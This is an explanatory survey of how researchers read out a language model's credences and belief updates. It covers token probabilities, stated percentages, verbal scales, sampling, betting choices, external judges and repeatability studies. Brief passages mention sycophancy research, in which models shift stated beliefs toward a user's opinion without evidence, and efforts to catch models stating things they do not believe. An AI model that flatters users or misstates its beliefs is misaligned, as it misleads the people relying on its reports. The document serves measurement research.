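# Measuring a language model's beliefs without an external judge: validity checks and controls

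## What is measured when a model reports its own beliefs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picking one. Many questions people ask them have no settled answer, so researchers ask the models for both an answer and its probability. They use these reported probabilities to decide when to trust a model, to see whether it changes its answers for good reasons, and to catch it stating things it does not believe, but this only works if the probabilities measure something about the model.

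Suppose a researcher asks a model how likely a central bank is to cut its interest rate before the end of next year, and the model answers 60%. The researcher lets it reason for a page and asks again, and it answers 75%. The outcome is still unknown, and nobody else has read the reasoning to judge how confident it sounds.

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. The credence before a given piece of reasoning or evidence is the prior, here 0.60, and the credence after it is the posterior, here 0.75. The update is the posterior minus the prior, here 0.15. If the researcher next shows the model a news article, 0.75 becomes the prior. A readout is the procedure that turns the model's behaviour into a credence. Asking for a percentage is one readout. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe two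 others. One is to ask a model a hundred times who directed *Fight Club* and count how often it answers David Fincher. The other is to have the model mark the claim that Fincher directed it as true or false, and take the probability that the model gives to the token "True". An external judge is a second model or a person who reads the first model's text and assigns that model a credence.

Bayes' rule fixes how far a credence ought to move. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

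posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from a credence of 0.60 to 0.75 doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3, so the model's update is right only if the considerations brought up in the page of reasoning are twice as probable if the bank cuts as if it does not. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns this multiplication into addition, so the same update adds log 2 to the log odds.

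Reasoning is an awkward kind of evidence because it gives the model no new information about the world. An ideal Bayesian would already have drawn every conclusion from what it knew, but real reasoners have not, so their beliefs can change as they think. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether a model's prior predicts its update, therefore treats the model's belief at the start of its reasoning as the prior and its belief at the end as the posterior, as one might for a person thinking through a problem.

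A model is calibrated when its credences match how often the claims turn out to be true. If it gives 70% to each of a hundred claims and seventy are true, it is calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if only fifty are true. Calibration alone doesn't show that a model can tell true claims from false ones, since a forecaster who always gives the historical average is also calibrated. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in small models of the Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among repeated answers, largely because it stayed near the average rate of correct answers, but it was only half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

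The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between credence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the bank cuts, the first forecast scores (0.60 − 1)², or 0.16, and the second about 0.06. If it does not, they score 0.36 and about 0.56. A single outcome therefore cannot show whether the update was sound, and scores are informative only over many questions.

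Coherence is the agreement of a set of credences with the rules of probability, and it can be checked without knowing any outcomes. A model that gives a 60% chance that a central bank will cut rates and a 55% chance that it won't has made an error whatever the bank does. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Nobody knows the answer, but the credences for even and odd still have to sum to one.

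### Three things the number could stand for

The 75% might be only what the model states when asked. It might also guide the model's decisions, or be encoded in its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question of machine belief into the last two of these, dispositions to act and internal representations. Stated credences are separate and can differ from both.

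Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give an example of a model whose decision does not fit its stated belief. The model puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2 to 1. The bet wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it does not, so its expected value at 60% is 0.8 points. Either the 60% did not guide the choice, or something else, such as risk aversion, also influenced it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a related gap between the reasons models give and the choices they make. A simple statistical model of a language model's past choices predicted its new choices 80% of the time, but the factor the language model named as decisive matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the time.

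A model's stated confidence also correlates only weakly with signals from inside the network. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with the probability the model computed for its chosen answer, across 30 models and eight classification tasks. The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135. It rose to 0.48 for averages over whole tasks, but those are little help in judging a single forecast. The computed probability is also an imperfect signal, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat it as the model's true belief. Zhang's and Ghosh's teams both studied openly available models, and Ghosh's were very small, but Smolin and Wilder found a much closer fit between reports and decisions in the most capable models they tested.

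### Whether there is a belief to measure

Some researchers set aside the question of whether a belief lies behind a model's output. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with their users), uses "belief" to mean only the probability that a model outputs, which it also calls a "behavioral commitment". If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7, then raises it to 0.95 after the user voices an opinion but offers no evidence, the study counts the shift as sycophantic regardless of what happened inside the model. (An opinion can itself be evidence, so the study also measures the shift when a third party holds the opinion.) Research by He and colleagues is likewise limited to expressed belief. Under this definition, a coherence test needs only the model's outputs, because it checks whether they are consistent with each other. A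 failure shows that the outputs are inconsistent but supports no conclusion about any internal state that produced them.

Interpretationism, a view that goes back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, is more permissive. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) roughly defines it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives Dennett's reply to the old objection that thermometers would then have beliefs. He holds that the attribution counts only where it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer fails that test because its physics explains everything it does. Whether a language model passes is an empirical question, which Smolin and Wilder have begun to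 test. For an interpretationist, the stated 75% is only one piece of the model's behaviour, and if the model bet as if the chance were 40%, that would cast doubt on whether it believes the figure it stated.

Sceptics deny that a model expresses anything when it outputs the sentence "I think it is 75% likely". In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a given occasion. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment depends on what she intends. They hold that language models lack the right kind of intentions, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning. They grant that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from those outputs. Someone who accepts the argument could therefore still use a calibrated 75% as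 an instrument reading.

Keeling and Street think it plausible, though unproven, that models have credences, but argue that the usual ways of measuring credences might fail to track them even if models have them. Training teaches a model to imitate human writing, so a report of 75% confidence may reproduce what a careful analyst would have written at that point. Good calibration would not rule this out, because a model can be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

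*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two general arguments against attributing mental states to language models. The first is based on how the models' abilities break down when a task changes slightly, and the second on how the models were trained. Grzankowski and colleagues find neither decisive. Against the first, people also make reasoning errors, such as judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason about conjunctions. Herrmann and Levinstein answer the second by arguing that a system can have the goal of predicting text and reach it in different ways, and that tracking the truth may be one way. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that ordinary attributions of belief to language models have some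 support, because belief requires less of a system than conscious experience does, but that further evidence could overturn them.

Such replies keep belief on the table as a hypothesis, but they do nothing to show that any particular readout measures it.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

Economists can get people to report their credences honestly by paying them according to the Brier score. Someone who reports a credence x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim proves true and 1 − x² if it proves false. A person whose real credence is 0.60 then expects to earn more by reporting 0.60 (76 cents) than by reporting 0.75 (about 74 cents). Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot receive the money and may not want it. They propose looking inside the network instead, and set four standards that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, to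 count as a belief.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right where one would expect the model to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a representation that is usually wrong about basic facts, such as the location of Paris, would not. But many other properties, such as "accepted by most Westerners", coincide with truth on a list of settled facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a classifier that used a model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%.

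Coherence requires the representation to obey logic and probability, to give the same result when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and to cover compound claims as well as simple ones. It can be tested without an answer key, but it is too easy to satisfy, because a representation of what most Westerners believe may also be fairly coherent.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for cities, numbers and job candidates. This matters in practice because only a uniform method lets researchers apply what they learn from questions with known answers to questions without them. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that the evidence so far counts weakly against uniformity, because the pattern that marks truth seems to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

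The use criterion requires a model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. In one illustration, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the representation was functioning as a belief.

The standards also apply to stated credences, with small changes. Nobody can check the accuracy of the interest-rate forecast yet, but a researcher can ask the model questions with known answers in the same format, test whether the forecast is coherent with related ones, and see whether the model acts on it. The standards cover updates less well. The textbook rule is that a new credence should equal the old credence conditional on what one has learned. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a language model's beliefs have to meet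 any such standard over time, and they note that philosophers agree far more about coherence at a single moment.

### Reliability, validity and the missing reference

Reliability is the share of the variance in a readout that reflects differences between questions and not noise. Suppose a model's stated credences have a variance of 0.0625 across a large set of questions, and repeating the same question produces a variance of 0.0125. The remaining 0.05 reflects the questions, and the reliability is 0.05 / 0.0625, or 0.8. That sounds respectable. With normally distributed noise of this size, though, two readings of one unchanged credence would differ by 15 points or more about a third of the time, and 15 points is the whole update in the interest-rate case. (Ghosh and colleagues use "reliability" in another established sense, for calibration error.)

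Validity is the degree to which a readout measures the belief it is said to measure. A readout can be highly reliable without being valid. A program that converted the length of each question into a percentage would return the same figure every time the question was asked, but it would not measure a belief. Predicting correct answers does not make a readout valid either. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) defines confidence as the probability that the chosen answer is correct given the system's own noisy internal evidence, and distinguishes it from a score that merely predicts correctness. For example, if the longer questions in a quiz are harder, question length predicts errors but is not the model's confidence.

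We can check a thermometer in melting ice, which we know is at 0°C, but we have no such reference for a model's beliefs. Suppose a model gives 75% to each of many events and only half of them happen. Its decisions and activations may have been consistent with 50%, in which case the stated figure was higher than its actual belief. Or everything in the model may have been consistent with 75%, in which case it reported its belief accurately but was wrong about the world. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both cases, but the first requires a better readout and the second a better model.

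An answer key shows which claims are true, but the researcher needs to know what the model believes. The closest thing to a known reference point is a question so easy that the model almost certainly knows the answer. If the readout gives a 40% probability that Paris is in France, the error is more likely in the readout than in the model's belief. Forecasts and contested claims don't allow this check because the researcher can't assume what the model believes about them.

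### What an external judge supplies

He et al. had a separate model, such as GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and assign it a credence. They argued that neither stated confidence nor token probabilities reliably reflect a model's degree of belief, and that users see the confidence the text conveys anyway. A judge also applies the same standard to every model, and it can score reasoning that never mentions a percentage without interrupting to ask for one. He et al. got consistent results with several judge models, which gives some protection against the quirks of any one judge but not against biases they share.

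Each judgement by an external judge takes another model call or an hour of someone's time, and an experiment with thousands of questions needs at least two judgements per question. Judges also make mistakes, some of them because of their own opinions. A judge that expects a rate cut, for example, may read a hesitant argument for a cut as a confident one. The main problem is that the judge sees only the text. If the model leaned towards a 75% chance of a cut but wrote a page of balanced prose, the judge will report something near 50%, and even a better judge couldn't recover the 75% because the text doesn't show it.

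Taking both numbers from the model avoids these problems, but the model then grades its own reasoning, with no independent reader. Its earlier answer of 60% is often still in its context, and it may simply adjust that figure by a plausible amount.

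## Choosing how to obtain the number

To get the 60% and the 75% in the interest-rate example, a researcher has to decide what to ask the model and how to turn its output into a probability. The methods differ in cost, in what they require from the model's provider, and in how they tend to go wrong. They can also give different numbers for the same question.

### Token probabilities

The researcher asks whether the central bank will cut its rate before the end of next year and tells the model to answer only Yes or No. The researcher takes the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its first token and rescales them so that they sum to one:

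credence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.42 and "No" 0.14, the credence is 0.42 / 0.56, or 0.75. The other 0.44 belongs to tokens such as "The" or "It" that could start a sentence instead. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls this "unexpressed mass". Researchers should report it next to the credence, because dividing by 0.56 hides it. Probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 also give 0.75, but a model with those values would almost never answer in the requested form. Spellings such as "YES" and "yes" are separate tokens, so researchers have to add up their probabilities before calculating the credence.

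In log odds, the readout is log P(Yes) − log P(No). It can show a move from 0.990 to 0.995, which doubles the odds but is lost when a model rounds to whole percentages.

The readout fails when the first token isn't the answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a program scored multiple-choice answers by their first character. Accuracy on one benchmark fell sharply when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, because models opened with words such as "Let" or "First". The program marked those replies wrong even if the model went on to give the right answer. With a Yes/No question, the same mistake would show up as a large unexpressed mass.

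Some providers don't release token probabilities. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, could not use this readout on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose API offered neither token probabilities nor control over temperature, the setting for how randomly the model chooses each token. All the other readouts described here need only the model's text, so they also work on closed models.

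### Stated percentages

The simplest way to get a credence from a closed model is to ask for a number. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models to end their answer with a line of the form "Probability: NN%", which a program then read. The prompt should make clear what the percentage refers to. Many studies ask a model how confident it is in its own answer, so a model that answers No with 80% confidence has a credence of 0.20 in the claim.

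The typical problem with stated percentages is that they crowd into a few high values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80 and 100% and was mostly a multiple of five. This is a particular problem for measuring updates, because a model that starts at 100% cannot go higher when it reads supporting evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that found stated confidence better calibrated and another that found token probabilities better for less common questions. It adds that the result can depend on the measure used to compare them, even when the answers stay the same. Researchers therefore have to compare the two on their own model and questions.

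### Words on a scale

A model can also choose a word such as "likely", which the researcher converts into a number. People usually talk about uncertainty in words like these, but the conversion only works if the model and the researcher use them to mean similar probabilities.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions of probability, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people did for most of the others, including "unlikely" and "improbable". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Some people place "possible" near zero and others near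 fifty.

If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than a human reader assumes, the reader will underestimate the model's credence. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that this upward shift is larger for negative words than for positive ones. The difference was only about two points and of borderline significance.

Another test checked whether each model used words consistently. Each model was given a number and asked for a word that described it, then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed by 15 points, and four of the smaller models missed by more than 25, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

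The prompt can define each word by printing a probability range beside it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). This removes most of the ambiguity but makes the scale coarse. A model whose confidence moved from 0.71 to 0.79 would choose "Very good chance" both times, and the researcher would record no update.

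### How often the model gives an answer

The *Fight Club* example counts answers over many separate conversations, so if the model predicts a cut in 75 of 100 replies, the readout is 0.75. For open questions, someone first has to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Fincher" and "David Fincher".

The share of Yes answers depends on the temperature. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25, and answers immediately. At a temperature of 1, it says Yes about 75% of the time. A temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at 0.8 the odds of 3 become 3^1.25, or about 3.9, and the model says Yes about 80% of the time. At zero it always says Yes. If the provider fixes the temperature, the researcher can still count answers but can't tell how much the setting has pushed the share toward 0% or 100%.

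A more basic problem is that the frequency of an answer can differ from the model's credence in it. A forecaster who thinks a cut is 75% likely, but must give a single best guess, will predict a cut every time. A model that behaves this way would get a readout of 1.00. Counting therefore works better for questions of fact than for yes-or-no forecasts, because a model that doesn't know a fact tends to give several different answers.

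Measuring agreement among sampled answers can work well on questions of fact and mathematics. Ghosh and colleagues compared readouts on 842 questions and found a better Brier score for agreement among ten sampled answers (0.147) than for confidence stated in words (0.171), even after calibrating the latter. Sampling took about ten times as much computation. Ten samples also give a coarse estimate. If the true frequency is 0.75, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a hundred samples.

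### Several weighted estimates

A researcher can ask the model for several estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and average them to avoid round numbers and extreme answers. In one of Jhang's examples, the model read a description of a keen birdwatcher and judged how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, it answered 2%. Asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted mean is 1.925%.

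The model conditions each of the five estimates on the earlier ones, so they are not independent measurements. Their spread shows how the model fills in a list, and a researcher shouldn't use it as a margin of error.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the method reduced the share of answers at 0 or 100% by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points in all 15 model set-ups, but in some it also made the updates much smaller. The study used everyday inferences for which only the correct direction of the update was known, so it doesn't show whether the smaller updates were better or worse. On problems with a computable answer, Jhang found that asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for unweighted estimates. Using or ignoring the supplied weights changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from asking for them, perhaps because this gave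 the model more to do.

### Answering or passing

Here the model can answer the question or pass, and the prompt states how many points each outcome is worth. The researcher never asks for a probability. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two and a pass earns nothing. If the model's credence in its answer is p, the expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p), which is above zero only if p exceeds 2/3.

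One choice shows only which side of 2/3 the credence falls on, but changing the penalty narrows the range. With a penalty of three points the threshold is 3/4, so a model that answers at a penalty of two and passes at three behaves as if its credence were between 2/3 and 3/4. This inference assumes that the model tries to maximise its expected points, and that assumption is the main weakness of inferring beliefs from bets and other decisions. A model with a trained habit of always answering would look more confident than it is.

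### Three formats that disagreed

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence stays the same when only the format of the question changes. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual datasets, PopQA and SimpleQA, and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. Each model answered six sets of 500 questions, for a total of 15,000 answers.

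In the first format, the model gave a whole number from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted into fixed probabilities. In the third, it chose between answering and passing, with the payoffs of +1, −2 and 0 used above.

The passing threshold, set before the test was run, was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats. A rank correlation is 1 if two formats put the questions in the same order, from least to most confident, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. All three pairs fell far short, with correlations of +0.126 between the number and the labels, −0.069 between the number and the choice, and +0.247 between the labels and the choice.

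The percentage format did particularly badly because it barely distinguished between questions. The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of the 15,000 answers. In the third format, they declined to answer 26.8% of those questions, even though answering at 90% confidence would have earned them 0.7 points on average.

This crowding lowers a correlation even if the model's underlying confidence is stable, because there is little variation left to compare. A two-way choice also limits how high a rank correlation can go. That limit is about 0.87 when half the answers are passes, so it can't explain the correlation of 0.247 between the labels and the choice unless the models passed almost always or almost never.

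The experiment covered only small models from one family. The word-and-number test by Petridis and colleagues suggests that larger models handle probability scales far more consistently, so the most capable models may not fail as badly. Still, the result shows that researchers who use a single format can't tell whether they have measured a property of the model or of the question. They can find out with little extra work by adding a second format for a sample of the questions.

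### Reasoning before the number

It also matters whether the model reasons before it answers. Kraisingkorn and colleagues studied models that predict shoppers' behavior, such as whether a customer will use a coupon. In the "scored" readout, the model had to answer YES or NO immediately, and the researchers took the rescaled probability of YES. In the "generated" readout, the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning, and the researchers then took the probability in the same way.

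They compared the readouts by how well they ranked customers. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen customer who acted gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The readout without reasoning ranked customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by as much as 14.5 points on a scale of 100. (For GPT-5.5, which hides its token probabilities, they compared a stated number given before the explanation with one given after it, and found a gap of 1.4 points.)

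For the model trained to write such reasoning, the correlation between its predictions on grocery coupons and each customer's past coupon use fell from 0.72 to 0.31 after the model wrote its explanation. Its probabilities also became extreme, with 87% of them below 0.02 or above 0.98. The explanations sounded plausible but often left out the most useful fact in the prompt.

Good ranking did not imply good calibration. One model's average scored probability was 0.76, although only 20% of the customers used their coupon, and its Brier score was 0.469. When asked for a number from 0 to 100 before any verdict, the same model ranked the customers almost as well, and its Brier score fell to 0.149. That is only slightly better than the score of about 0.16 that a forecaster would get by giving every customer the average rate of 20%. For another model, whose token probabilities were already well calibrated,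 asking for a number made the ranking worse without improving anything else.

A badly calibrated readout can still be useful for measuring updates. If it overstates every credence by the same amount in log odds, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts the prior from the posterior. But if the error changes after the model writes some reasoning, as the extreme probabilities suggest it can, that change will look like an update.

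All of these tasks came from retail, and most of the models had special training for them. The untuned model showed much smaller differences, from 2.2 points in favour of reasoning to 3.9 points against. Whatever the size of these differences, a prompt that asks a model to explain its thinking and then give a probability returns a posterior, so measuring an update requires getting the prior before any reasoning. If a model does hidden reasoning before it replies, even a request for the number alone may return a credence that reasoning has already changed.

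### A judge's reading of the text

An external judge can score any model whose text is available, including old transcripts. What its score measures depends on its instructions.

He and colleagues told the judge to give its own probability after each reasoning step, "as an independent third-party observer". This measures what the judge believes after reading the text, which can differ from what the text conveys about the model's belief. If a model argues very confidently for a rate cut and the judge finds the argument weak, the judge should report a low number under these instructions, but a high one if it had to estimate the writer's confidence.

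He and colleagues checked their main judge, GPT-4o, against three other models and two people. Its scores had correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 with those of the other models. The correlation was 0.88 with one person and 0.72 with the other, but they rated only 20 and 18 problems, respectively. The researchers concluded that judge bias was highly unlikely to explain their results.

Research on how models' opinions affect their judging gives reason to doubt this. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how persuasive an argument was, regardless of whether they agreed with it. One model gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1 out of 7. Changing "can" to "cannot" raised the score to 6, although the new sentence offers no more argument than the old one. People gave both sentences a 1.

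All 15 models in the study showed the bias, and telling them to ignore their own views did not remove it for harmful claims or misinformation. To rule out that the models were only rewarding truth, Zahraei and colleagues trained a model on invented documents that praised a fictional person. The model's rating of the bare claim that he was smart rose from 1 to 6, and training another copy on critical documents had the opposite effect.

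Rating persuasiveness is a different task from estimating a credence, so the size of the bias may not carry over. The bias is still a serious concern for a judge that reads contested claims, especially if the instructions ask for the judge's own belief, because its opinion is then part of the answer by design. Other studies support this concern. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference answer they had to use contradicted what they had learned in training. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows. The judge that had first read a false warning scored the transfer 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

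The text a judge assesses can also influence its verdict. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that, on questions about images, ordinary plausible explanations shifted judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. A page of reasoning about interest rates is this kind of explanation, so it could shift a judge's verdict too.

Agreement between judges does not rule out a bias they share. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the credence the text conveys (variance 0.04), an opinion all the judges picked up from similar training data (variance 0.02), and the judge's own random error (variance 0.015). Two judges' scores will then correlate at 0.06 / 0.075, or 0.80. If the judges shared only the text, a correlation of 0.80 would mean that each judge's scores correlated with the text's credence at about 0.89. With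 the shared opinion, the true figure is only about 0.73, and the correlation between judges cannot distinguish the two cases. Correlation also ignores constant error, so judges whose scores are all ten points too high can still correlate perfectly.

People are a better check because they are less likely to share the models' biases, but two people rating about twenty problems each is too small a sample to be conclusive. A more direct test would be to give the judge equally confident texts for and against the same claim. If its scores depend only on the texts and not on its own view, and a text arguing for a rate cut scores 0.80, the text arguing against it should score 0.20.

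Self-report avoids the judge's opinions, but it has the format problems described above and depends on the model reporting its credence correctly. Self-report in at least two formats is the better starting point for studying what a model believes. A judge is more useful for studying what readers will take from the text, provided it is instructed to rate the confidence that the text expresses.

### One conversation or two

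A researcher who takes both numbers from the model also has to decide whether to keep the prior in its context window (the text it can draw on while writing) when asking for the posterior. If the earlier 60% is still there, the model may repeat it for consistency, or give a different number because a second request suggests that something should have changed.

Separate context windows prevent this. To measure how a news article changes the model's belief, one call contains only the question, and another contains the question and the article. Jhang used separate calls like these to obtain priors and posteriors in *Hearsay or Fact?*.

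Reasoning takes one more step because the model has to produce it first. The researcher asks for the prior in one conversation. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model to reason about the question without stating any figures, because a phrase such as "roughly 60%" would become a new anchor. The researcher then asks for the posterior in that same conversation, so the model sees its reasoning but not its earlier number.

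Separate context windows make the measured update noisier, because it contains the random error of two independent readings. A shared window can make the readings look more stable than they are, because a model that copies its first answer will appear to have no noise.

In the study by He and colleagues, the judge saw the whole chain of reasoning and gave the prior and every later credence in a single reply. Its estimate of the prior could therefore reflect the argument's conclusion. Showing the judge one more step at a time, in separate calls, would avoid this but cost more.

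A shared context window is the right choice when a researcher is studying the conversation itself, such as how a chatbot revises a forecast it has already given a user. Separate windows are safer for testing whether evidence or reasoning changed the model's credence.

### Which readout suits which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable readout | Works without token probabilities | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
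| Detecting small updates | Token probability, in log odds | No | The model's first token is often neither Yes nor No |
| Getting forecasts from a closed model | Stated percentage, given before any explanation | Yes | Answers crowd near the top and at round numbers |
| Studying how a model expresses doubt to users | Word on a scale, with printed ranges if the researcher needs numbers | Yes | Models and people give the same word different values |
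| Finding factual answers that are likely to be wrong | Agreement among repeated answers | Yes, but the provider may fix the temperature | High cost; a model that always gives its best guess looks certain |
| Reducing answers of 0 and 100% | Several weighted estimates | Yes | Updates may shrink and errors may grow |
| Checking whether a stated credence fits a choice | Answer or pass, with several penalties | Yes | The choice also reflects attitudes to risk and habits of answering |
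| Measuring the confidence that a text conveys | External judge, told to estimate the writer's confidence | Yes | The judge's own opinion affects its reading |

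## Measuring how much the number varies when nothing has changed

A model that answers the same forecasting question in two separate conversations often gives two different numbers. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how extra news coverage can mislead forecasts, measured this variation as a baseline. Its main forecaster, built on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, answered the questions twice with different random seeds (the starting points for its random choices). The forecasts moved by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% flipped. Each forecast was the median of five attempts, so single answers probably varied more.

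A repeatability study measures this variation in whichever readout a researcher plans to use. It requires no answer key or external judge, and researchers should run it before measuring updates.

### Four kinds of repetition

The simplest way to repeat a measurement is to send exactly the same prompt several times, each time in a new context window. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends 5 to 100 runs, depending on how variable the answers are. The 2025 paper also warns about caching, where a provider stores an answer and returns it again, which would make the model look perfectly consistent. Providers sometimes update models without notice, so the repeats should be close together in time.

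Next, the researcher rewords the question without changing the claim. "Before the end of next year" can become "by 31 December next year", but "within twelve months" is a different forecast. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also requires the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring to stay the same. In a test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the overall score. A fifth wording changed the answer format by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ended before reaching an answer. Messing excluded it because counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%.

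The researcher also changes the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first. The researcher can ask for "Yes or No" in half the prompts and "No or Yes" in the other half. Averaging the two cancels a constant preference for the first option. Messing cites earlier work in which small changes in the order of answers moved models by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking.

Finally, the model reasons again from scratch and gives a new posterior. To separate the effect of the reasoning from randomness in the final answer, the researcher copies each chain of reasoning into several new conversations and asks for a credence in each.

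Refusals and unreadable answers count as missing data. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) leaves its noise estimate undefined when a question gets fewer than two valid replies, because a model that always refuses would otherwise look perfectly stable.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a researcher takes 100 questions, writes four versions of each (some with the options reversed), collects five chains of reasoning per version and asks for two credences after each chain. That gives 4,000 readings, each of which is a sum:

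reading = overall average + question + wording + reasoning path + residual

If the parts are independent, their variances add, and the researcher can estimate them one at a time, starting with the residual. Two credences that follow the same chain differ only in the residual, so the variance between them estimates the residual variance. The variance between the averages for different chains is the variance from the reasoning path plus half the residual variance, so the researcher subtracts that half. Similar subtractions then give the variance from wording and from questions.

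Say the results are 0.04 for questions, 0.002 for wording, 0.004 for reasoning path and 0.004 for the residual. The last three add up to a noise variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The reliability of a single reading is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80

A wording can also shift every credence by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Psychometricians therefore distinguish relative reliability, which ignores uniform shifts, from absolute reliability, which counts them as error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines both for averages over several models and prompts. Using the same wording for the prior and the posterior keeps a uniform shift out of the update.

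Reliability also depends on the choice of questions. If the variance between questions were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the same noise would give a reliability of only 0.50. Researchers should therefore also report the noise in percentage points. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance was between survey responses. The three prompts were identical, so this figure doesn't include the effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10 to 34% of the variance came from repeated sampling of the same model.

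Published breakdowns of variance can use similar labels for different things. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), "repeat effects", meaning differences in how well whole runs went, explained only about 1% of the variance in results on reasoning tasks, while about a quarter remained unexplained. If a model gets different questions wrong each time but the same number overall, that variation falls into the unexplained quarter. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each combination of question and prompt only once, so it treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound that may include ordinary variation between runs.

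### What averaging removes

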